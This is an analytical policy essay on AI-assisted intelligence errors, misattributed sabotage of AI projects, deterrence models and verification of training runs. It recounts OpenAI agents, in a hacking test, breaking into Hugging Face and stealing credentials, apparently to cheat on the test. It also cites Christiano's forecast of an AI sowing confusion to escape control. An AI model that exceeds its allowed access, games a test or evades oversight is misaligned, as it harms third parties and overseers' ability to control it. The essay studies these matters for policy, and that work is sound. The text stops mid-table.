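American agencies were already moving toward using AI in 2024, when Microsoft offered OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, although the product still needed accreditation (Fortune, 2024). Hegseth sped up this shift in January 2026 with an "AI Acceleration Strategy". According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the memo announcing it promised to put leading AI models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel". Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists the deals with several AI companies that followed.

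The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.3 million users within five months, by the department's count. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes the department promoting it as a way to "conduct deep research, format documents, and even analyze video". The analyst used AI for both research and formatting, though it is unclear whether the analyst used GenAI.mil. The choice of tool may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

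Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under different safety standards, and that no single set of rules covers how to verify AI-generated information before acting on it. The senators also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era policy on AI in national security. They want standards that keep every AI-generated error out of distributed intelligence. No agency has kept out every human error, so it would be easier to enforce a rule that analysts must disclose what AI contributed and that someone must check it against the sources.

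### Do the tools make analysts worse?

No public trial appears to have compared the error rates of intelligence reports written with and without AI. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other users. Defense One (2026) describes a January study from Wharton, which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results and sometimes follow an answer they know is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A February paper from Princeton found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people false confidence in what they already believed. Intelligence analysts have training and supervisors that ordinary users lack, so the effect on them could be smaller. But several veteran officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust the tools too readily.

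The best counterargument is that analysts also make terrible mistakes without AI. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), a Chinese-language article from 环球时报 (Global Times), reports that some social media users accused the US military of blaming AI for old weaknesses, citing Iraq and al-Shifa.

In late February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. The senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated map data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had already reported that people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account in which investigators found two main failures: officials had missed an analyst's note that the building was a school, and the relevant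 computer systems did not share information. Software that searched every file on a target before a strike might have found the note.

The same kind of search could have helped in the Iraq case, for example by showing the Army's rocket analysts the dimensions they had missed. In both cases people failed to find a document that existed, and a person can confirm such a finding in minutes by opening the document. The analyst in 2026 instead asked for a conclusion that no document contained.

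The CIA plans to use AI both to draft analysis and to check it. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) quotes the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, saying in April that AI co-workers would within a few years "help draft key judgments" and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Such a check could have caught the ship report if the software had required a source for the cargo claim. Graves, who studies intelligence failures, worries about an earlier stage, when a model selects and ranks reports for an analyst. The model's choices determine what the analyst will treat as important, and the analyst may never see what it left out.

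Speed can also cancel out a gain in accuracy. GZERO Media (2026) cites an estimate by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that Maven, the military's main AI targeting system, went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included language models. She thinks the ability to cross-check them is eroding. Suppose a unit writes 100 assessments a week, 2% of them wrong, and reviewers check them all, catching 90% of the errors. About one false assessment gets through every five weeks. If AI raises the output to 500 and halves the error rate, but reviewers still have time for only 100 chosen at random, about four get through every week. If the reviewers instead check the 100 most likely to lead to an attack, they miss only about one error every ten weeks among those 100. In this example, the result depends much more on which reports people check than on how accurate the software is.

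### Using AI to watch a rival's AI projects

A government monitoring foreign AI projects would have strong reasons to use these tools. The evidence ranges from chip shipments and power contracts to job advertisements, satellite images and intercepted messages, and no team of analysts could read all of it. The false report about the ship also came from mixed evidence of this kind.

A chatbot's claim about a rival AI project would be harder to check than the claim about the ship. Officials could compare the claim about nuclear components with a manifest, and as a last resort they could have inspected the hold. No document lists what a data centre is training. If a chatbot concluded from true facts about chips, electricity and secretive hiring that a site was close to superintelligence, a reviewer could confirm every fact but have no way to test the conclusion.

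Constant monitoring would also multiply false alarms. If software assessed each of the 207 Chinese AI data centres on Strider's list daily and wrongly raised an alarm once in a thousand assessments, it would produce about 76 false alarms a year. An analyst who expected to find a secret race could cause more by asking leading questions, given the tendency the Princeton researchers found.

Asking a second agency may not help. An opinion article summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* predicts that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department will all rely on the same models, so their assessments could agree because they share one mistake. A second alarm from another copy of the same model, given the same data, would add little evidence.

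China could make the same error about American data centres. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) finds that China is pursuing similar military uses of AI, while Chinese experts warn that the technology could intensify escalation. In 2024 the two governments affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that statement does not cover an intelligence report that leads to sabotage. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in Global Times, Shen Yi of Fudan University proposes that the two countries agree on ways to stop technical failures from becoming crises, without sharing models or sensitive data.

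The boarding also involved aircraft crews, armed teams and several layers of command, which gave many people a reason to ask whether the report was true. A few specialists could tamper with a rival's training run from their desks without most of their colleagues knowing. Sabotage of this kind, which MAIM's proponents expect states to try first, would therefore give officials fewer chances to catch a false report.

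## Stuxnet and the Hugging Face attack: finding out who did it

A state whose AI project fails may have to guess whether anyone attacked it, and if so, who. Iran took about a year to learn that malware was breaking its centrifuges. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face knew within days that an intruder had broken in, but it learned which company was responsible only when that company contacted it.

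### A year of broken centrifuges

In June 2009 someone released a computer worm, later named Stuxnet, to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of that type often broke without sabotage, though not usually in such numbers.

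*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs among their own staff. These were reasonable guesses, since Iran bought embargoed equipment in secret and had good reason to expect bad parts. IAEA inspectors could see that Iran was replacing the centrifuges, but the journalist Kim Zetter (2011) explains that they had no right to ask why, because their job was to track nuclear material. They did not learn the cause for nearly a year.

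European security researchers found the Stuxnet worm on computers all over the world and worked out that it would do damage only under conditions matching those at Natanz. If it had stayed inside the plant, Iran's engineers might have gone on blaming the parts for the breakages. Even in December 2010, Albright and his co-authors wrote only that Stuxnet could have caused the breakages.

The researchers had identified the worm's target, but not who made it. The security company Kaspersky Lab concluded that only an attacker with a state's support could have built it. In May 2011 Gary Samore, the White House coordinator for arms control, said he was glad that Iran was having trouble with its centrifuges. A year later David Sanger of The New York Times reported, from interviews with unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had made the worm together. Neither government has formally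 admitted this. The attribution is probably right, but it took three years and relied on motive, hints and leaks.

Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, conceded in late 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, calls this admission out of character for such a secretive government.

### How Hugging Face found its attacker

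Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and stolen credentials. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the developer Simon Willison used a talk by OpenAI to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
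| 9–13 July | The intruder is active, by Hugging Face's later reckoning |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI asks whether it has been affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI finds an attack on its own systems and links it to a test of its agents' hacking skills |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel credentials found in its investigation, and learns that the company has already done so because the attacker used them |
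| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names its own models as the attacker |

Hugging Face did not accuse anyone in its disclosure. It had analysed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but did not know which AI model had taken them. It had hired outside investigators and told the police. On 20 July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, still assumed that people had started the agent. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle*, that his staff had probably stopped the attack before "the initiating humans were put in the loop".

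After OpenAI confessed, Delangue wrote that Hugging Face had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated. It may have, but the company had not said so publicly before then. The data the intruder looked at was a better clue. Thomas Wolf, the company's chief science officer, said it browsed cybersecurity datasets instead of anything a criminal could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. This made ordinary crime less likely, but an intelligence service might have browsed the same data.

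Matching credentials settled who had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had found them in its own investigation, and Hugging Face knew that its attacker had used them. Tracing the connection would have helped less, because the agents had attacked from an uninvolved party's machine. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face was still correcting its account of the third parties on 30 July.

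OpenAI did not know on 16 July that its own agents were responsible, so if a journalist had asked, it could have denied responsibility in good faith. A sincere denial from a laboratory, or from the government that oversees it, is therefore weaker evidence of innocence than it used to be.

OpenAI later brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to check its findings (OpenAI, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the two research organisations looked only at events from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine.

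### If the victim had been a Chinese state laboratory

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) predicts that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company. Americans would have had a precedent for suspecting China, because in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude. Tech Policy Press discussed that case alongside the attack on Hugging Face.

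It would have been just as worrying if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese state laboratory. Officials in Beijing would have known that American strategists were discussing how to disrupt Chinese AI projects, and an American AI system would have just entered one. The laboratory would probably have kept the intrusion secret, so OpenAI would have had no public disclosure to compare with its own records. If OpenAI had found the laboratory's credentials anyway, it would have had to decide whether to tell a foreign government, and American officials would surely have wanted a say in that decision.

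Chinese investigators might not have believed even a full confession. Suppose they are sure that the agents were American, and think there is an 80% chance that Washington sent them and a 20% chance of an accident. Suppose also that a company would confess after 90% of accidents, and that an American agency that had been caught might arrange the same confession half the time. The confession then raises the probability of an accident from 20% to only about 31%. CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood would not have added much, since all three are American and worked at OpenAI's request.

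The investigators could have learned more from their own machines. An intruder that took the answers to a hacking test and left the training runs alone would not look much like a saboteur. This evidence might have calmed Beijing, and governments often don't retaliate against foreign hacking. The danger would have been greater if an important training run had happened to fail in the same week.

### Several suspects and a noisy signal

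The best available model of this problem, by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which is either nothing unusual or evidence of an attack that points more or less clearly to one suspect. It decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

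The defender can make three kinds of error, and each has happened. Iran's failure to notice Stuxnet was a missed detection. A false alarm occurred in 2018, when the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. Hackers hired by the party's Michigan branch had staged it as a test. The third error, misattribution, occurred in 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. It traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team there. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

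In the model, punishing the right attacker is worth y to the defender and punishing the wrong one is worth y − 1, which is a loss because y is below 1. If β is the probability that a suspect is guilty, retaliation pays when:

β > 1 − y

With y at 0.3, the defender has to be more than 70% sure. An attacker strikes when its gain exceeds the extra risk of retaliation that the attack brings. Only the extra risk counts, because a state that does nothing might still be punished for a false alarm or for someone else's attack.

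One aggressive state therefore makes the others bolder. In an invented example, suppose the United States will retaliate for a sabotaged training run if it is more than 70% sure who did it. Only China and Russia are suspects, and every attack leaves traces, which point to the right country three times in four. If the two attack equally often, traces that point to Russia are right 75% of the time, and the United States retaliates. If China starts attacking twice as often as Russia, the same traces are right only 60% of the time, because more of them now come from Chinese attacks. The United States then does not retaliate, so Russia has less to fear from attacking.

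Russia's own attacks then make it more suspect again, so attacks do not keep escalating. The model always has a single equilibrium, meaning one stable pattern of attacks and retaliation, but every attacker is more active in it than before.

This is a problem for MAIM because a state that threatens sabotage becomes the obvious suspect whenever a rival's project fails, so others can sabotage the project with less risk of being blamed. The model supports Delaney's worry that Washington would blame Beijing for Russian sabotage, and suggests that Moscow would attack more often as a result.

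### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements in intelligence always help the defender, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks that it can correctly attribute. Detecting attacks that it cannot attribute may do harm.

In their example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of the attacks by each country. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli. Half of the Saudi attacks it detects also look Israeli, and the other half are unmistakably Saudi. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi.

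| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran detects | 67% | 100% |
| Chance that Israel is guilty when an attack looks Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| Chance that Saudi Arabia is guilty when an attack looks Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| Opportunities that Israel takes | 80% | 100% |
| Opportunities that Saudi Arabia takes | 50% | 100% |

Iran can no longer be sure enough that attacks that look Saudi are Saudi, so it stops punishing them. Saudi Arabia then attacks whenever it can. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran's certainty about those also falls below 75%, and it stops punishing them too. Iran now detects more attacks than before but retaliates against none.

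Looking for perfect proof can also backfire. In another of their examples, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses. When an apparent North Korean attack lacks the code, American officials doubt their other evidence and retaliate less often, so North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

Milder weapons can also weaken deterrence, because a defender that is unsure of the culprit is tempted to use them instead of a response that attackers would fear. In the model, adding a weapon more destructive than the existing ones always strengthens deterrence. But the model leaves out retaliation by an innocent, nuclear-armed state that is attacked by mistake. With AI sabotage, that retaliation is the main danger, so this result is a poor reason to threaten missiles.

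### What a failed training run could mean

Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, including faulty chips, corrupted data and programming errors. Suppose an important run collapses and investigators find traces of a hacking tool that a rival state has used before. The figures below are invented.

| Cause | Share of all failures | Chance of finding such traces | Share of failures with such traces |
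|---|---|---|---|
| Bug or hardware fault | 90% | 2% | 31% |
| Insider | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Rival state | 6% | 50% | 51% |
| Third party | 1% | 80% | 14% |

Investigators can find suspicious traces after an ordinary bug because large networks contain signs of old or unrelated intrusions, which nobody searches for thoroughly until something breaks. On these figures, a government that retaliates against the rival is wrong about half the time.

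How strongly officials suspect a rival depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. If the rival has publicly threatened to sabotage AI projects, they might assume it causes 20% of failures instead of 6%, and that bugs cause 76%. The same traces would then make them about 79% sure that the rival did it. They would be just as sure if the threat was a bluff and the rival had never touched a training run, and they would be wrong every time. Iran made the opposite mistake with Stuxnet. Its engineers knew how often their machines broke and did not think of a foreign attack.

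Better diagnosis of ordinary faults would help. If investigators could explain most bugs, leaving only 0.5% with unexplained traces, the probability that the rival was guilty would rise from 51% to about 66%. But the probability that the third party was guilty would also rise, from 14% to about 18%, because checking hardware does not expose planted evidence.

Third parties do plant evidence to implicate another state. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Baliga and colleagues show that such an attacker does best by imitating an aggressive state whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. In an AI race, that would probably be the state that had threatened sabotage most loudly.

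The model assumes, however, that attackers only want to escape punishment and do not care whether another attacker suffers retaliation. A state that could not compete in AI might sabotage an American training run so that Washington would strike China. Such a state would want investigators to find its false evidence, and would have a reason to try again if they missed it.

### Deniable sabotage

The best argument for covert sabotage is that it spares the victim public humiliation. Bashar al-Assad could play down Israel's unacknowledged raid on his reactor, and Iran's government could do the same with Stuxnet. A leader who can blame a failed training run on faulty chips faces no public demand for revenge.

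But Assad knew who had bombed him. He could avoid humiliation because the public did not know, and his own knowledge kept him from blaming someone else. After covert tampering, the victim's government usually does not know either, which makes the saboteur somewhat safer but creates the risk of a wrong guess. The saboteur could tell the victim privately, but that would amount to a confession that the victim could publish at any time.

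Saboteurs may also give too little weight to the risk of misattribution because others suffer the harm. If Iran had acted on its suspicion of domestic saboteurs, it would have punished its own innocent technicians. In the simple rule for when to attack, C is the attacker's own loss, so it excludes retaliation against a bystander unless the fighting spreads.

Deniability probably worked for Stuxnet partly because there were few foreign suspects. The United States and Israel were working together, so mistaking one for the other would have made little difference. An American AI company sabotaged in 2026 would have to consider China, Russia, its own employees and, since July, AI agents that another company had lost track of. The case for leaving the victim to guess is weaker when there are more suspects.

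### An AI system that wants confusion

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, warned that an AI system trying to escape human control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He said it would be "very unclear what is happening" if a government tried to shut the system down, and the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies.

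Christiano was mainly describing confusion within a country, but the same tactic could work between countries. If a system damaged an American training run and left traces of Chinese tools, both governments would truthfully deny responsibility, and each could suspect the other of lying.

This is a forecast, and OpenAI's agents are not an example of it. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat on a test, and there is no public evidence that they meant to frame anyone. Even so, the victim needed the company's help to identify them. In the table of failed training runs, a system that set out to mislead would belong in the row for third parties, but nobody has the records to estimate how large its share should be.

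## Measures proposed to prevent mistaken sabotage

Most proposals for preventing mistaken sabotage would give governments better information about one another's AI projects before anyone attacks. Others would slow down a government that is about to act on bad information, or limit the harm if it goes ahead.

### What MAIM's proponents suggest

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to spell out the escalation ladder in advance, so that each side knows how the other would respond to a dangerous project. The owner of a data centre hit by a cyberattack would then be less likely to see the attack as the start of a war. This would reduce mistakes about an attacker's motives but wouldn't help the attacker judge whether the project was dangerous.

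They also urge states to develop more ways of sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack, so that nobody has to resort to missiles. They point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many such attacks. This makes the escalation ladder harder to interpret, since it means little to a victim that mistakes sabotage for a bug.

They also suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A rumour of a bunker could convince a rival that a state was preparing to race, so an agreement might prevent some false alarms. But since Iran attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf, owners have had an ordinary reason to protect their buildings, which would make the agreement harder to keep.

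Building data centres far from cities would limit the harm from a mistaken strike without making one less likely. It might make one more likely, because it lowers C, the loss from attacking a harmless project. If L, the loss from ignoring a dangerous one, is ten times C, halving C lowers the threshold for attacking from a 9% chance that the project is dangerous to about 5%.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes mutual observation as its most direct remedy for false alarms, which would help states avoid sabotaging data centres that only run consumer services. The proposal is modelled on the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. Aerial photographs can show missiles but not training runs, so observers would have to go inside the data centres. States can also abandon such arrangements when relations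 worsen, which is when they need them most. The United States left Open Skies in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, though they call the idea speculative. An AI system inside the data centre would read the code and commands and report only whether the site was creating a dangerous new model, so the foreign government would learn no trade secrets. But officials would receive a conclusion without the evidence, which would make it as hard to question as the false report about the Chinese ship. The owner might also feed the inspector decoy code, and each government might suspect the other of tampering with the inspector.

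A proposed joint off-switch would let several states halt a project together. After a false alarm, the owner would lose some computing time instead of a building. But few governments would accept the switch unless they were sure that rivals could not use it against them in a war.

### Lines that outsiders can monitor

MIRI judges MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, whose vagueness MIRI sees as the main flaw. The other four are that rivals can carry out their threat, that they are willing to, that the harm outweighs what the threatened state hopes to gain, and that the state's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

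MIRI mainly proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the gathering of enough chips in data centres to train a frontier model. Outsiders can observe factories and large buildings more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, so they would make fewer mistakes about whether a rival had crossed the line.

Governments would know less about what crossing this line meant, though, because a factory that makes AI chips supplies banks and hospitals as well as anyone trying to build superintelligence. MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of AI's benefits. If governments had agreed on the line, an attack on a violator would at least not depend on a guess about the violator's intentions. A state that imposed the line on its own would be threatening its rival's chip industry.

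A compute limit could also miss a dangerous project. A limit low enough to cover a training run as small as DeepSeek-V3's would cover many ordinary commercial sites as well.

MIRI proposes combining threats with inducements, such as a promise to share AI's benefits. Barnett and Scher ask whether benefit sharing and credible promises of non-aggression could help states move from sabotage threats to a verified agreement. Like greater resilience, these measures would lower L and so raise the confidence a government needs before attacking.

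### Declaring large training runs

An agreement to monitor compute would start with a threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Negotiators could express it as a total number of arithmetic operations or as a processing speed. They would also have to specify which types of chip count toward it.

Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, a commentary for War on the Rocks, describes how an agreement between the United States and China might work:

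1. Developers declare any training run above the threshold before they start it, and the agreement bans undeclared runs of that size.
2. National laws require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, meaning records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.
3. A technical office run by both countries compares the records with lists of chips and other evidence.
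4. If something doesn't match, the office asks for limited access to the site.
5. The two governments decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what follows from one.

Chips could also produce cryptographic statements of how their owners had used them, which outsiders could check without learning the details of the training.

In Daley's version, states may train whatever they like as long as they give warning. This would reduce both false alarms and missed detections. In the earlier example of 1,000 data centres, an alarm had a 27% chance of being right. Suppose that 98% of harmless sites have valid records, and that a secret project successfully fakes them 10% of the time. If a site that triggered an alarm has valid records, the probability that it hosts a secret project falls to about 4%. If it has no valid records, the probability rises to about 94%.

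Those figures depend on careful bookkeeping. If a fifth of harmless sites had gaps in their records, a gap would raise the probability only to about 62%. A government that treated every gap as proof would repeat the mistake analysts made over Iraq's missing records.

A developer could evade the system by splitting a run into pieces below the threshold, renting chips in a country outside the agreement, or using types of chip the agreement doesn't cover. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves consumer graphics chips for later research and does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Daley notes that a real system would need cooperation from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

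*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how national intelligence agencies pass tips about suspected undeclared sites to nuclear inspectors, who combine them with their own information and investigate. A state with doubts about a foreign data centre could likewise send its evidence to the joint office before considering sabotage. The state would risk exposing its sources, and the office would have to get inside the data centre before any evidence there was removed.

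### Daley's warnings from arms control

In early 1963 Washington and Moscow were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept, and according to Daley, neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

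Negotiators would face the same question about data centres. In the earlier example, one round of checks on 1,000 sites produced 67 alarms. With seven inspections a year, a government could follow up about one alarm in ten, and with three, about one in 22. Either number would leave most alarms unresolved, which would matter much more if governments answered alarms with sabotage.

Moscow had reason to resist more visits, because inspectors can spy. Daley's first warning comes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. The problem is worse for technologies with many uses. An inspector counting battleships in a shipyard would also see other warships and merchant vessels, and an inspector in a data centre might learn about its customers, its security and the layout of its power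 supply, which would help a saboteur.

Daley also warns that some doubt always remains, because limits on what inspectors may see limit what they can rule out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists the burden of proving a negative among the main difficulties. A company can show inspectors the run it declared but cannot easily show that it has no others.

His third warning is that each remedy can make another problem worse. Better AI tools would help inspectors spot a hidden training run in a set of records, but would also help them work out the owner's secrets from those records, so the owner would want to release less. Opponents at home could point to the remaining doubt and demand more intrusive checks, which the other government would see as more spying.

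Daley's argument leaves a use for monitoring, since he thinks warning alone would be valuable if both sides wanted it. But he assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leading state that did expect one would lose part of that advantage by giving warning. MAIM's proponents think many governments will fear such a monopoly, so an agreement to monitor would be hardest to reach when the temptation to sabotage was greatest.

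AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, finds only partial support in the history of arms control for the idea that riskier weapons get stricter verification. It suggests that AI agreements could most feasibly begin with less intrusive measures, such as monitoring requirements. These would be easier to negotiate but would leave more doubt about the projects governments fear most.

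### How ready the tools are

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the SS-25, which the treaty didn't ban but which had an identical first stage, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts. The inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Measurements of working chips can provide similar evidence about AI, but only with access to the site.

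A cryptographic method could reduce the conflict between access and secrecy. An article in Lawfare explains that a company can apply an agreed program to its private data and show a rival the result without revealing the data, along with proof that it used the right program and data. A company could use this to show that a run stayed below a limit, but governments would still need to know that they had found all its chips.

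These methods are not ready for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed international proposals and found that they depend on tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade". The missing tools include meters on chips, cryptographic proof that training complied with the rules, and ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets.

A simpler approach is to watch the data that enters and leaves a building. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes a "Glass Perimeter" that would split the light in a data centre's fibre-optic cables so that the owner and a foreign observer each received a copy of the traffic. Their electronics would never touch, which would make tampering harder. Most of the remaining work appears to be engineering with existing technology, but the project is at an early stage. The observer would still have to interpret the traffic, and the system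 would fail if the owner had a cable that the observer didn't know about.

In August 2026 the blogger nacicankaya wrote in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that interest was growing but the field lacked skilled staff, money and coordination. Publishing the research is also risky. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that it could serve as a guide for evaders.

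For the next few years, a government that suspects a rival will probably have to rely on espionage, satellite images and whatever the rival is willing to show it. Even crude declarations would help, but no one could check them with much confidence.

### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency line for AI since 2023. When they met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese tend to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Quiet talks about a channel resumed in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

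On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council as calling it a channel for "AI incidents".

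Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence" ("SI"), not only the future systems that strategists fear. An official who received an urgent message about a "super intelligence incident" could badly misunderstand it, so the two governments should at least agree on the label.

The channel could do the most to prevent misattribution. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who warned that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A message would be more convincing if it arrived early. In the earlier example of American agents in a Chinese state laboratory, a confession after the event raised the probability of an accident only from 20% to about 31%. A call from Washington before the laboratory had noticed anything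 could raise it much further. If American officials managed such a call after half of accidents, but a government that had sent the agents on purpose would make one only 2% of the time, the call would raise the probability from 20% to about 86%.

But Washington can call early only if it learns of an incident quickly, and in July 2026 OpenAI needed days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Triolo thought one likely trigger for notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan expected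 the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the new dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the meeting, Trump favoured minimal safeguards, but when asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which suggests that new reporting duties for companies may take a long time to arrive.

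Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. By late November neither government appeared to have published a definition of an incident or said who would answer the calls. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

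Even a finished channel would not suit a regime of sabotage threats. A government that had secretly tampered with a rival's training run would have to lie or stay silent if the rival called to ask about it. If the rival later discovered a lie, it would have little reason to believe the government's next call, even a truthful one about an accident.

### Brakes inside a government

A government can restrain itself without other states' agreement by fixing a standard of evidence before a crisis. Jacob Stokes's call for agencies to work out what intelligence they would need implies such a standard. Officials could write down how probable a dangerous project must be before they attack, how many independent kinds of evidence they need, and the values of L and C they used. This mainly reduces false alarms, because frightened officials who wanted to raise L in a crisis would have to justify the change.

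The standard can fail if analysts raise their probability estimates to meet it, much as fear of another surprise influenced their judgments on Iraq. A president can also ignore it, as Trump dismissed his agencies' published judgment on Iran in 2025.

Independent review would catch different mistakes. People who had not written the report would re-examine the original evidence, ideally without knowing the report's conclusion, and would have the authority to delay the operation. A review like this stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. To reduce misattribution, reviewers should also ask who else could have caused the event. They would add little if they used the same AI model as the original analysts, or if secrecy excluded specialists, as it may when sabotage is covert.

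Reversible steps would reduce the harm from a mistake and leave time to discover it. A government could ask the rival privately about a suspicious site, then request a visit, then briefly interrupt the site's power, and destroy equipment only as a last resort. But the target of a brief power cut cannot know that it will be brief, and the same site may serve hospitals. Officials may also be tempted to use steps that seem minor against many harmless sites. Questions and visits carry less risk, because the target knows who is asking and why.

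### If there is no time to wait

The main objection to all these measures is that a dangerous project might succeed while officials are still checking. If an intelligence recursion took only days to weeks, as David Abecassis thinks possible, a two-month review would have the same effect as deciding not to act.

The earlier example shows when this objection is right. An alarm has a 27% chance of being correct, and L is ten times C. A government that waits attacks only if a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm. The table gives the expected loss at one suspected site, assuming that attacks work and the target doesn't retaliate.

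| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
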